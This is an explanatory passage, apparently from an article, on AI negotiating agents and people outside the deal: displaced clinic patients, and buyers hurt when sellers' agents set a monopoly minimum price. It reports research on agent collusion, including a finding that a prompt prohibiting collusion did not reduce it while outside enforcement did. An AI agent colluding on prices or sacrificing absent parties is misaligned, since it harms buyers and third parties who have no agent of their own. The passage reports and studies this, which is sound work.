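The clinic had no free appointments, so every urgent booking displaced a routine patient, who had no agent in the negotiation. These patients did well only because the researchers counted a booking as a success if somebody rebooked the displaced patient. Agents sometimes protect an absent person, even at their own user's expense. When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, it was usually because they had offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

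Buyers fare worse when sellers' agents choose the rules. In Lee's market, raising the price by 54%, from the competitive level of 1.33 to the monopoly level of 2.05, increases each seller's profit from 0.08 to 0.20. The share of buyers who buy nothing rises from about 2% to 24%. A common minimum price is symmetric for the sellers and gives them equal outcomes, so it would pass any fairness test applied only to the agents making the rule.

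Giving everyone affected a veto would protect them, but games that suit everybody quickly become rare as players are added. Another approach is to tell the agents to consider outsiders. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5 mini responded to prompts telling them to avoid collusion. But Lee describes an experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested several models and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prompt prohibiting it did not.
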